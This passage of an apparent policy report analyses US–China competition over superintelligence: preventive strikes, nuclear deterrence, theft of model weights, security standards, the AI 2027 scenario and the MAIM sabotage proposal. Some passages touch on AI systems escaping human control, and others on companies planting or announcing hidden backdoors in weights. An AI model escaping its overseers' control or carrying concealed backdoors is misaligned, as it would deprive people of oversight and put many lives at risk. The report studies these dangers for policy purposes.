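- The United States might hide how far it has got. But a project of this size would leave traces in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
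- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. But that requires a very close race, in which neither side could spare resources for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that China might attack the United States even though it has nuclear weapons. China might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Having a non-nuclear option could therefore make an attack more likely. This argument has some merit, but Katzke and Futerman do not fully address the trade-off China would face. A small strike might stay limited but would slow the United States only briefly. A strike big enough to remove the American lead would have to hit many sites across the country, and no Chinese leader could be confident of how Washington would respond.

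Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system that could overpower the world's armies would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, since rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere, and that such progress would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

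From these dangers they conclude that both countries would prefer a world in which neither builds superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table seems to list the last two pairs the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

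Apart from the 10, these are the payoffs in Schelling's game. Holding back is better if the chance that the other side is racing is below eight ninths, or about 89%. Even quite poor verification could therefore be good enough, since a government would only need some evidence that its rival was probably complying.

This result depends on the 2, the value assigned to winning alone. If a government valued winning alone at 12, it would race whether or not the other side did, and the game would become the prisoner's dilemma that RAND uses. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they expect a winner to face war, loss of control and the collapse of its democracy. Someone who thinks their own engineers can control the system will choose a higher number. The danger to democracy also matters less to Beijing, where the ruling party might welcome a tool that concentrated power in its hands.

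They offer another example of how governments could end up racing even if both fear the result. Suppose Washington sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it has reason to go ahead, because that carries the lower risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the technology were no safer.

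The argument is convincing against people who call for a race because superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. They can't assume that China sees the stakes clearly enough to race but not to consider an attack. The argument is much weaker against someone who wants to stay ahead for ordinary commercial and military reasons and expects no such advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead.

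### How much the first mover would gain

Military history gives many reasons to doubt that the first country to develop a new weapon keeps its advantage. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany had comparable ships within about three years. Britain was also the first to send tanks into battle, in 1916, but Germany used them best in 1940. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in those years. However, the American arsenal was still small for most of that period.

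The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains cases like these in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). How much a country gains from a new technology depends on whether it can afford the technology and reorganise its forces around it, and the inventor is often not the best at either. An army that received a superhuman AI planner tomorrow would still have to rewrite its doctrine, retrain its officers and decide when to trust the planner.

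Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI might help to invent its successor, which none of these inventions did. If it does, the historical cases would be a poor guide.

But faster research speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a new submarine detector takes six months to design and three years to build, test and deploy across an ocean. Designing it ten times faster shortens the whole project from 42 months to a little under 37. The same limit applies to satellites, missile interceptors and ships. An AI-run factory might shorten the later stages too, but someone would first have to build the factory, and rivals could watch the construction.

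Hacking is the main exception, because a cyberweapon is almost entirely design and its owner can use it the day it is finished. The first mover's advantage is therefore likely to appear first in hacking, as Mitre suggested. That advantage could be large and frightening without being decisive, since a country with a crippled power grid can still launch its missiles if it has kept them off the network.

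### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Mitre's cyber strike would matter much less if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a well-prepared victim could, and the arithmetic of a disarming strike supports him.

Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly what outside analysts thought China had in 2025, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, six would survive, and the attacker's chance of destroying all 600 would be 0.99^600, or about one in 400. If AI raised the chance for each warhead to 99.99%, there would still be a 6% risk that at least one survived, and one warhead can destroy the centre of a city.

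This calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. A hidden flaw in the command network could disable all of them at once, and AI is becoming good at finding such flaws. That is the most worrying route to a disarming strike. But an attacker that relied on a single flaw would risk losing its cities if the defender had secretly fixed it.

A deterrent that survives also weakens the case for a preventive attack. A laggard that can still destroy the leader's cities in ten years does not need to bomb data centers now to stay independent. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a superintelligence does not give its owner a decisive advantage if other states can still deter that owner. The leader could still gain a great deal from faster growth, better spying or an edge in a conventional war over Taiwan. Those gains would matter to China, but it is hard to see how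 preventing them would justify the risk of nuclear war.

The Soviet Union faced a similar fear in 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A working shield would have let the United States attack without fear of retaliation. Soviet leaders responded with protests, arms talks and plans for cheaper ways to get past it. They did not attack, and the United States never built the shield Reagan described. But Soviet leaders had years to see whether it would work, and a sudden advance in AI might not give a rival that much time.

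On technical grounds, then, AI seems unlikely to make nuclear deterrence fail in the next few years. But political leaders may not know this, because Fearon's argument relies on details of submarines, decoys and command systems that few of them have studied. Generals also have professional reasons to assume the worst about a rival's new weapon.

### What leaders in Washington and Beijing seem to believe

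If beliefs matter as much as Burdette and Demelash find, the best guide to the current danger is what the two governments think AI will do. Their public statements give only a rough idea of this. The Trump administration, for example, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean only a chatbot.

President Trump has been relaxed about AI for most of the autumn. On September 24, while hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that by the end of the summit the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

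Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump proposed more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". A president who thought that AI would soon decide which country ruled the other would be unlikely to list it alongside farm products.

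The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). In an interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also wanted American companies to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was concerned about hacking today and did not describe a lead that would end the rivalry for good.

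American export policy also suggests that Washington is not convinced the next few years will settle the balance of power. If it were, it would probably sell China no advanced chips at all, but China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, with a licence. Washington has tightened other restrictions, including on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad.

China is still buying few of the chips it is allowed to buy. Like Lohn in April, Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to Beijing's plans for its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Turning down foreign chips to help domestic factories mature would be a strange choice if Beijing expected a decisive breakthrough within two or three years. Suspicion of American hardware could also explain the choice, so the evidence is suggestive at best, though a decision that requires a sacrifice is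 still better evidence of a government's expectations than a speech.

Chinese statements on the dangers of AI have grown stronger. In September 2026, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*) that Beijing worried less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. China had dismissed a week of dire warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering".

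Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a similar warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk he had seen in such an authoritative outlet.

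The essay is evidence that people close to the party leadership take runaway AI seriously, but weaker evidence that they fear an American superintelligence. Qing Yuan says that AI is reshaping the international balance of power, and complains about countries that impose export controls and put their own security above everyone else's. But Qing Yuan describes the threat to survival as coming from AI itself, as a danger that crosses borders and that no country can handle alone, and does not suggest that the first country to develop superintelligence will dominate the rest.

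Qing Yuan also warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. This is closer to Schelling's fear than to Fearon's. As a modest remedy, the essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. It doesn't call for slower development. Some readers see the essay as reflecting the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

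Chinese developers are talking openly about AI that improves itself. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think in terms of superintelligence. If that is right, they accept that AI could improve itself but do not expect this to produce a runaway lead, and one startling model could change their minds.

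Neither government is acting as if it expects to be helpless against the other within a few years, so the pressure for a preventive attack is probably low now. But some of the evidence could be misleading. Intelligence agencies and general staffs may be much more worried than presidents appear at summits, and a government that had begun to consider an attack would have good reason to hide it by continuing to discuss routine subjects such as farm trade.

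## How the possibility of theft changes the incentive to attack

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to copy the model instead of bombing the data center. Stealable weights can therefore give the lagging country less reason to attack, but they can also give the leading country more. A simple calculation helps show when each effect is likely to be stronger.

### A model of theft and attack

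The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are hypothetical. They illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate the risk of war.

The laggard thinks there is a probability d that the leader's advantage will become decisive, in which case the laggard would lose L. If d is 0.5 and L is 100, a laggard that waits and has no spies expects to lose 50.

The possibility of theft reduces the laggard's expected loss from waiting from d × L to d × L × (1 − s), where s is the chance that the laggard steals the leader's model and that the copy restores parity.

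An attack costs the laggard C, which includes retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and it has a chance a of keeping the lead from becoming decisive. Assume that an attack also ends the laggard's access for theft, because the victim would search its networks, expel suspected spies and move its weights. Attacking then costs C + d × L × (1 − a) on average, which is less than waiting when

C < d × L × (a − s)

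A laggard that attacks gives up its chance of stealing parity (s) for a chance of destroying the lead (a), so the attack is worth only the difference between the two chances. If a is 0.7 and the added loss from attacking (C) is 20, the laggard attacks when s is below 0.30. With s at 0.1, it expects to lose 45 by waiting and 35 by attacking, so it attacks. With s at 0.5, it expects to lose only 25 by waiting, so it does not attack.

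The leader, by contrast, values its lead at G and expects to lose s × G through theft. Attacking the laggard's computers would have a chance b of stopping the laggard from using the stolen copy, so the leader gains by attacking when s × b × G exceeds its loss from the attack. If b is 0.6, G is 60 and the loss from the attack is 20, the leader attacks when s is above 0.56.

Between 0.30 and 0.56 neither side attacks, because the laggard has a good enough chance of catching up by theft and the leader has a good enough chance of keeping its model to itself. With these numbers, the laggard attacks when security is very good, and the leader attacks when it is very poor.

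### Which assumptions carry the result

The peaceful range is easy to lose. Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Laggard attacks if s is below | Leader attacks if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| An attack costs either side 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| An attack costs either side 40 | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| The lead is more likely to be decisive (d is 0.8, and G rises in proportion to 96) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
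| The laggard can go on stealing after it attacks | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The cost of attacking matters most to the decision. A cost of 20 could represent a 10% risk of a nuclear war that would be twice as bad for the attacker as domination by its rival. If the risk is 20%, the cost is 40, and neither side attacks, however easy or hard theft is. Theft therefore affects the decision only if leaders think they could probably keep the fighting limited. Burdette and Demelash's finding that the overall probability of war is low suggests that most leaders would not think they could.

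When the cost of attacking is low enough, the range of s in which neither side wants to attack disappears. At a cost of 10, both sides want to attack if s is between 0.28 and 0.50. Untraceable sabotage may well have a cost that low, although it would be less likely to work than a missile. Stealable weights might then prevent missile strikes without preventing sabotage.

The same thing happens when both governments become more certain that the lead will be decisive, because the laggard then has more to lose and the leader has more to protect. A breakthrough that convinced both governments could therefore make both more dangerous.

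The probability s is the chance that China both copies the model and restores parity with it, so it can be lower than the chance of copying the file. If China has an 80% chance of copying a model, but its shortage of chips leaves only a 40% chance that the copy restores parity, s is 0.32, barely enough to keep it from attacking. If tighter export controls, meant to keep China behind, cut the 40% to 30%, s would fall to 0.24 and an attack would become worthwhile.

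The two governments may also disagree about s. A laggard knows how good its spies are but can't say so, and a leader that has just found an intruder may think it is losing many secrets. If the laggard privately puts s at 0.2 and the leader puts it at 0.7, both have reason to attack, even if the true figure is 0.45, which is within the peaceful range. The model also leaves out Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which would shrink that range from both ends.

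### Why the change to better security could be the most dangerous time

Suppose s is 0.5 today, so the laggard expects to lose 25 by waiting and has no reason to attack. It then learns that the leader is hardening its project, which will lower s to 0.1 and a to 0.2 before the lead can become decisive.

Once the work is finished, an attack will be pointless, since the laggard would lose 20 by attacking and save only 5. The work isn't finished yet, so the laggard could attack now or steal today's model while it still can. The theft has only a 0.2 chance of restoring parity, because today's model will probably be obsolete by the time the lead matters.

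| Laggard's choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 20 + 50 × 0.3 | 35 |
| Steal today's model | 50 × 0.8 | 40 |
| Wait | 50 × 0.9 | 45 |
| Attack after the hardening | 20 + 50 × 0.8 | 60 |

Attacking now gives the laggard the smallest loss of these options, so a purely defensive measure has made it attack when it would otherwise have waited. Stealing today's model and then attacking would reduce the loss further, to 32, as long as nobody noticed the theft. The laggard would prefer theft alone only if today's model had more than a 0.30 chance of restoring parity.

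This is a version of the commitment problem, because nobody could hold the leader to a promise to leave its rival some way of keeping up.

Governments have attacked before because they expected to lose the chance if they waited. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it was loaded with fuel. Israel explained that bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so its deadline for attacking was the reactor's start-up date.

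A rival can also read the timetable for better AI security. In *Security* (2025), a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said the group wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group's later draft standard envisages a switch to SL5 that a company could complete within six months. Three years of gradual improvement, which companies might never finish, probably wouldn't make any government panic, but a six-month switch in the middle of a race to superintelligence looks much more like the hardening in the table.

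The leader could avoid the problem if it did the work so quickly and secretly that its rival learned of the change too late to act. But a rival that discovered the work halfway through would have even less time to decide, and would probably wonder what else the leader was doing in secret.

Weights and buildings also take different amounts of time to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. A company that secured its weights first could spend years with s at 0.1 and a still at 0.7, and throughout that time the laggard would do better to attack than to wait. Katzke and Futerman point out that security against theft would probably mean extreme centralisation, which makes a project easier to destroy in a single attack. If centralisation raised a to 0.8, the laggard's loss from attacking would fall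 to 30, while its loss from waiting would remain 45.

Protecting the buildings first is better, because an attack with less than a 0.4 chance of success is never worthwhile with these numbers, whatever the value of s. But this order works only if the laggard doesn't expect the leader to secure the weights next. If the laggard does expect that, it has the same reason as before to attack early.

### The argument that stealable weights keep the peace

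One reason China might never attack American AI projects is that it may hope to catch up, according to Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). If progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal weights "deep into the intelligence explosion", a large American lead may never appear, so China would not need to attack to prevent one.

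China's access would have to be "deep" because a single early theft would soon lose its value. The access would have to last through the months when the American models were improving fastest, which is also when their owners would be guarding them most closely. Delaney adds that China's shortage of chips might keep it from competing even with the same models. He is far from sure that the hope of catching up would restrain China. If China expected American superintelligence to leave it powerless, he estimates about a 60% chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months, through hacking, sabotage or something worse.

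*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft makes a decisive lead less likely than supporters of a race suppose. To dominate a rival, a state might need AI many steps ahead of the rival's, for example at level 30 when the rival's is at level 15. A rival that can steal the best model, and has the skill to use and improve it, will rarely be that far behind.

*Against racing to AGI* models the race as a simple game between two states. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. The paper lowers that 4 to 3 because theft and sabotage make a decisive advantage harder to reach. A state that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing. This conclusion depends on the exact payoff for racing alone, since even 3.1 would make racing the better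 choice again.

Good security has the opposite effect, because it makes winning more valuable and losing worse. In the model above, when s falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader's expected value from its lead rises from 30 to 54, and the laggard's expected loss from waiting rises from 25 to 45. Both have more reason to spend heavily and cut corners, even if neither ever attacks.

Recent experience gives little evidence that weak security slows a race. The leading American companies are still racing even though their security is only near SL3. But they compete mainly with one another for customers, and a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money even if a foreign state later copies the model. Governments with strategic aims might respond more to the risk of theft than companies do.

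Russia may be harder to deter than China because it cannot hope to win the AI race, so it depends entirely on disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety write that states with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of doing either.

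The argument about theft is less convincing than the one about disruption. Russia's s is already low because Russia has too few chips to reach parity even with a stolen model, so better security could not reduce s much. Russia would lose more if hardening also made sabotage impossible. The outcome also depends on how much Russia trusts its nuclear deterrent.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI companies should protect their weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but should not try to keep out the most capable states. They give several reasons:

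- Security good enough to stop a superpower could take years of extreme effort, and might still fail.
- It would force out many foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals.
- It would increase the risk that rivals escalate to attacks on AI projects.
- Public release of a dangerous model may be much worse than theft by a superpower, because anyone could then use it to build a biological weapon and nobody could take it back.

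The last point is the strongest. The United States and China have lived with each other's nuclear weapons for decades, and each has cities to lose in a war. A terrorist group has no such reason for restraint. But it is hard to build a defence that stops terrorists without also stopping China. As AI strengthens weaker attackers, a company that wants to keep criminals out in two years may need defences that would stop many states today.

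Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies could announce that they have put hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have. Doubts about whether a stolen copy is safe to use might discourage theft, but in the model they lower s just as better security would, and they could do so overnight. If stealable weights make a rival less inclined to attack, a convincing announcement would weaken that effect.

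### The argument that they make war more likely

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting model weights from theft in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. One of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, describes the scenario that worries him most. Just before the United States automates AI research, China steals the model that can do it. Even if China had been far behind, it immediately starts its own intelligence explosion, and the American lead disappears.

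Both countries would then have to rush. China might skip safety precautions to get ahead, and the United States would do the same for fear of Chinese domination. Even if the United States won narrowly, it would have had to take enormous risks with a technology it barely understood. A country would have some time to make its systems safe if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

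In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion. The possibility of theft makes such a pause much riskier. If a rival has a 10% chance of stealing the model each month, the leader has only a 53% chance of getting through six months without a theft. At 2% a month, the chance is 89%.

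A leader in that position might skip the pause and use its advantage while it still has one. Rushing gains it less than it may think, though, because a rival that stole this model could probably steal the next one too. The leader is most tempted to rush when it thinks that its security is poor today but will improve soon, or that one more step will make its lead impossible to overcome.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly warns that theft could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage and make a race worse. "Years" probably overstates the American lead over China, which is a matter of months. The United States would have to build the sort of lead Aschenbrenner wants before theft could threaten it.

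Theft could also spread dangerous models well beyond the two main rivals. Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea, especially North Korea's biological weapons program. American officials think the program has only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms, and a stolen superintelligence might remove that limit. A shortage of chips would do little to prevent this kind of work.

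Each theft also creates another copy that could leak. If three governments hold stolen copies and each has an independent 5% chance a year of losing control of its own, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 14% in a year and 54% over five years. A balance between Washington and Beijing that relied on stealable weights would therefore become more dangerous as more states acquired them.

The leader might also use force. Burdette and Demelash worry most about states protecting a monopoly on AGI, and theft is the quickest way to lose one. The second half of the model describes this case. But the leader would have to find and disable the right computers, and a copy of the weights would probably survive somewhere, so b may be well below 0.6. With these numbers, the leader never attacks if b is below one third, even if theft is certain to restore parity.

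Aschenbrenner's remedy creates a risk of attack. He reports one security expert's estimate that China, if it made theft its top priority, could probably steal AGI weights even after a crash security program by private companies. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. If that project succeeded, s would be far inside the range in which the laggard attacks.

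He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least at first, because each side will want to disable the other's clusters before the other gains a permanent lead. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

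The deal would not need to be very generous. With s at 0.1 and a at 0.7, the laggard stops wanting to attack once its loss from American dominance falls from 100 to about 67. But China would have to believe the promise, and it has good reason not to because of the commitment problem. The offer would also come too late. Aschenbrenner would make it once China had clearly lost, but China would have to decide earlier whether to attack, while an attack could still change the result.

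### How theft can look like sabotage

We have assumed so far that the victim knows what the intruder wants. In practice, the victim would find an unfamiliar program on a server, or unusual activity on an employee's account, and would have to guess the intruder's goal.

Scholars of international relations call the wider problem a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, and these frighten another state into doing the same. ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a scholarly discussion of Ben Buchanan's book on the subject, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Buchanan applied it to hacking and called the result the cybersecurity dilemma. States break into each other's networks partly for defensive reasons, but they can easily use the same software to spy or attack.

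In *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a summary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan gives the example of an American agency that hacked Chinese hackers and learned their past victims, next targets and tools. This was useful for defence, but anyone in China who discovered the intrusion could reasonably have taken it for preparation for an attack. Buchanan concludes that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose.

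An AI developer that found an intruder would have to check whether the intruder had altered the model, its training data or its saved checkpoints, and might pause training while it checked. Even a thief who only copied the weights could therefore cause some of the delay that a saboteur wants.

The United States would have similar reasons to break into Chinese networks. If it suspected a theft, it would want to find out where the copy was and whether it was running. China would then discover American intruders in the computers it was using to catch up, just when it had most reason to fear an attack on them. Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about theft by superpowers, but even they put stealing weights on the same step of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training runs, above ordinary spying.

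*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, considers how the discovery of a network intrusion might turn a crisis between the United States and China into a war. Militaries break into networks well before a conflict so that they can disable those networks if needed. A government that found such an intruder during a standoff might use force before the intruder did any damage.

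Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence that hacking affects conflict between states in this way. When the United States discovered in 2015 that Chinese hackers had taken its security-clearance files, it did not retaliate with force. A few months later, President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies.

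That record is reassuring, but those files could not design the next generation of weapons. An intruder in a system that both governments thought might decide the balance of power would alarm them more than any they have found so far. Neither government has had to react publicly to such a discovery, because nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen frontier weights.

### Theft and retaliation in "AI 2027"

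*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four other writers published in 2025, follows such a theft and its consequences month by month. In the scenario, the American company OpenBrain leads its main rival, the Chinese company DeepCent.

In mid-2026, Chinese leaders consider stealing a model called Agent-1. They think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its defences. They could wait for a better model, but by then they might be unable to get in.

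They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. An insider's login gives them control of about 25 servers, each of which sends out roughly 4% of the model. The theft takes less than two hours. The theft depends on OpenBrain letting each server send close to a gigabyte a second. Under RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a research server, sending each piece would take almost 30 years.

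An AI system that monitors traffic detects the transfer. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has already isolated its main computing site. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

Even with the stolen model, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August and progressing half as fast, mainly because it has fewer chips. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers. In Beijing, the hawks want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips, and the doves want to try stealing the weights again.

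In this scenario, theft therefore both provokes the leader and gives the more cautious people in the laggard's government an alternative to war. But the scenario is not evidence that either would happen, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose how the president would react. They could just as plausibly have written a president who imposed sanctions or kept the theft secret.

A real theft of the same importance did not lead to an attack. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, gave its design to the Soviet Union, and historians often estimate that he and other spies saved Soviet scientists a year or two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following January. The United States sped up work on the hydrogen bomb, mainly because of the Soviet test, though the news about Fuchs strengthened the case for hurrying. The comparison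 with AI is loose because the Soviet Union already had a bomb by then, which made an attack riskier. Still, the case suggests that a leader who discovers a theft is more likely to speed up development than to start a war.

### Whether SL5 would make war less likely

People who disagree about SL5 often have different attackers in mind. Supporters usually imagine a leader losing its margin for safety or a reckless state obtaining a dangerous model, while opponents imagine a laggard that has run out of alternatives.

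Delaney advises against pursuing SL5 for those who want the United States and China to restrain each other through threats of sabotage. He argues that weaker security lets each country see what the other is doing and makes cyberattacks more effective, which makes both less likely to resort to missiles. For those who would rather the United States race ahead, he recommends protecting data centers early, reassuring China and promising severe retaliation for any attack.

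*Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that once hacking and sabotage stop working, a worried rival would have only ballistic missiles left, and might fire them at the wrong building because it could no longer tell which one mattered. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect a race between opaque, heavily secured projects to cause panic.

These objections are serious, but they assume that what the laggard saw would reassure it. A spy inside OpenAI or Anthropic might report that a breakthrough was still years away, or that it had happened last week. The first report could prevent a war over a false alarm, but the second could start one. Barnett and Scher want researchers to study which kinds of security might be harmful because they limit what other countries can see. A company could protect its weights from theft and still let inspectors see how many chips it was using and for what.

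SL5 would have drawbacks even if no rival reacted to it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, argues that state-proof security would considerably slow all AI research, including safety research. The slowdown might use up part of the time that a leader gained by protecting its lead.

The best time to secure the weights is probably while neither government is very afraid. In the model, if the laggard thinks there is less than a 29% chance that the lead will become decisive, attacking is never worthwhile, even if theft is impossible. Recent statements and actions by Washington and Beijing suggest that both put the chance below 29%. Aschenbrenner also wants developers to start early, but his reason is that a sudden security crackdown on the verge of superintelligence would disrupt research much more than gradual improvement would.

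Starting early avoids a sudden deadline, but it doesn't permanently remove the laggard's motive to attack. If the weights are secure (s is 0.1) and the data centers are still easy to destroy (a is 0.7), the laggard will want to attack once it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above one in three. If it expected theft to restore parity half the time, it would not attack even if it were certain that the lead would otherwise be decisive. A leader that secures its weights therefore also needs to make its data centers harder to destroy, or give the laggard some other reason to think it can survive falling behind.

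## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hardening an AI project can frighten a rival into attacking it early. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in March 2025, both sides instead leave their projects exposed. Neither tries for dominance because each expects the other to sabotage the attempt. Much of the later writing on AI and deterrence responds to this proposal, and most of the responses are critical.

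### Why exposed projects might keep the peace

The argument begins with the danger that one country's superintelligence would pose to all the others. Its owner could use it to dominate or destroy them, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself might destroy them. Other governments therefore have reason to fear the project whatever its owner intends. In a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the owner's allies would worry about a loss of control. A government that fully trusted Washington's intentions might still want to stop an American project that it thought Washington could not control.

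The next step in the argument is that a frontier project is easy to disable by attacking its training runs, buildings or chip supply. A developer that tried to protect all three would fall behind developers that didn't.

A government that knows this should expect its rivals to wreck any superintelligence project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to fund one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this stalemate could begin without a treaty, as long as both governments understand their position. *Against racing to AGI* adds that mutual sabotage has the advantage of making each side slow the other's work instead of speeding up its own, as it would in a race.

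Hendrycks and colleagues both predict and recommend this outcome. In their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expected MAIM to become the default but wanted Washington to make its position on destabilizing projects clear to rivals.

They also want governments to preserve the balance deliberately, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles, so that each would stay exposed to retaliation. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding not to bury or fortify the largest data centers. Governments would probably find that harder to keep. The missile defences of the 1970s worked badly and had no other use, so the two countries lost little by giving them up. But fortifying a data center also protects it from criminals and terrorists. The United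 States left the missile treaty in 2002, once it wanted the defences.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses by severity. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary because milder measures would be enough.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a rival is building and how far it has got |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, tampering with data, stealing weights |
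| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Kinetic attack | Striking the data center itself |
| Broader hostilities | Threatening or attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. It also lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

A reader defending MAIM, commenting on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by Wildeford and Delaney, gave a reason for putting weight theft on the second rung even though it leaves the project running. The reader argued that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's is what threatens the state, and that theft narrows this gap just as sabotage does.

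The reasoning holds only if a state fears a superintelligence that its rival controls, because having a copy then makes the state safer. If the state fears a system that nobody can control, stealing the weights leaves the original running and adds a second one.

A leader that adopted this escalation ladder could also treat the theft of its weights as an attack on its project, so a laggard that stole them to avoid a violent conflict might provoke one.

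### Deterrence or a license to attack

Under nuclear deterrence, a country can build and keep its weapons, and its rival strikes only after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country disables a rival's project while it is still in development. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It is closer to prevention than to preemption, the term they use, because the rival may have no plan to attack anyone soon.

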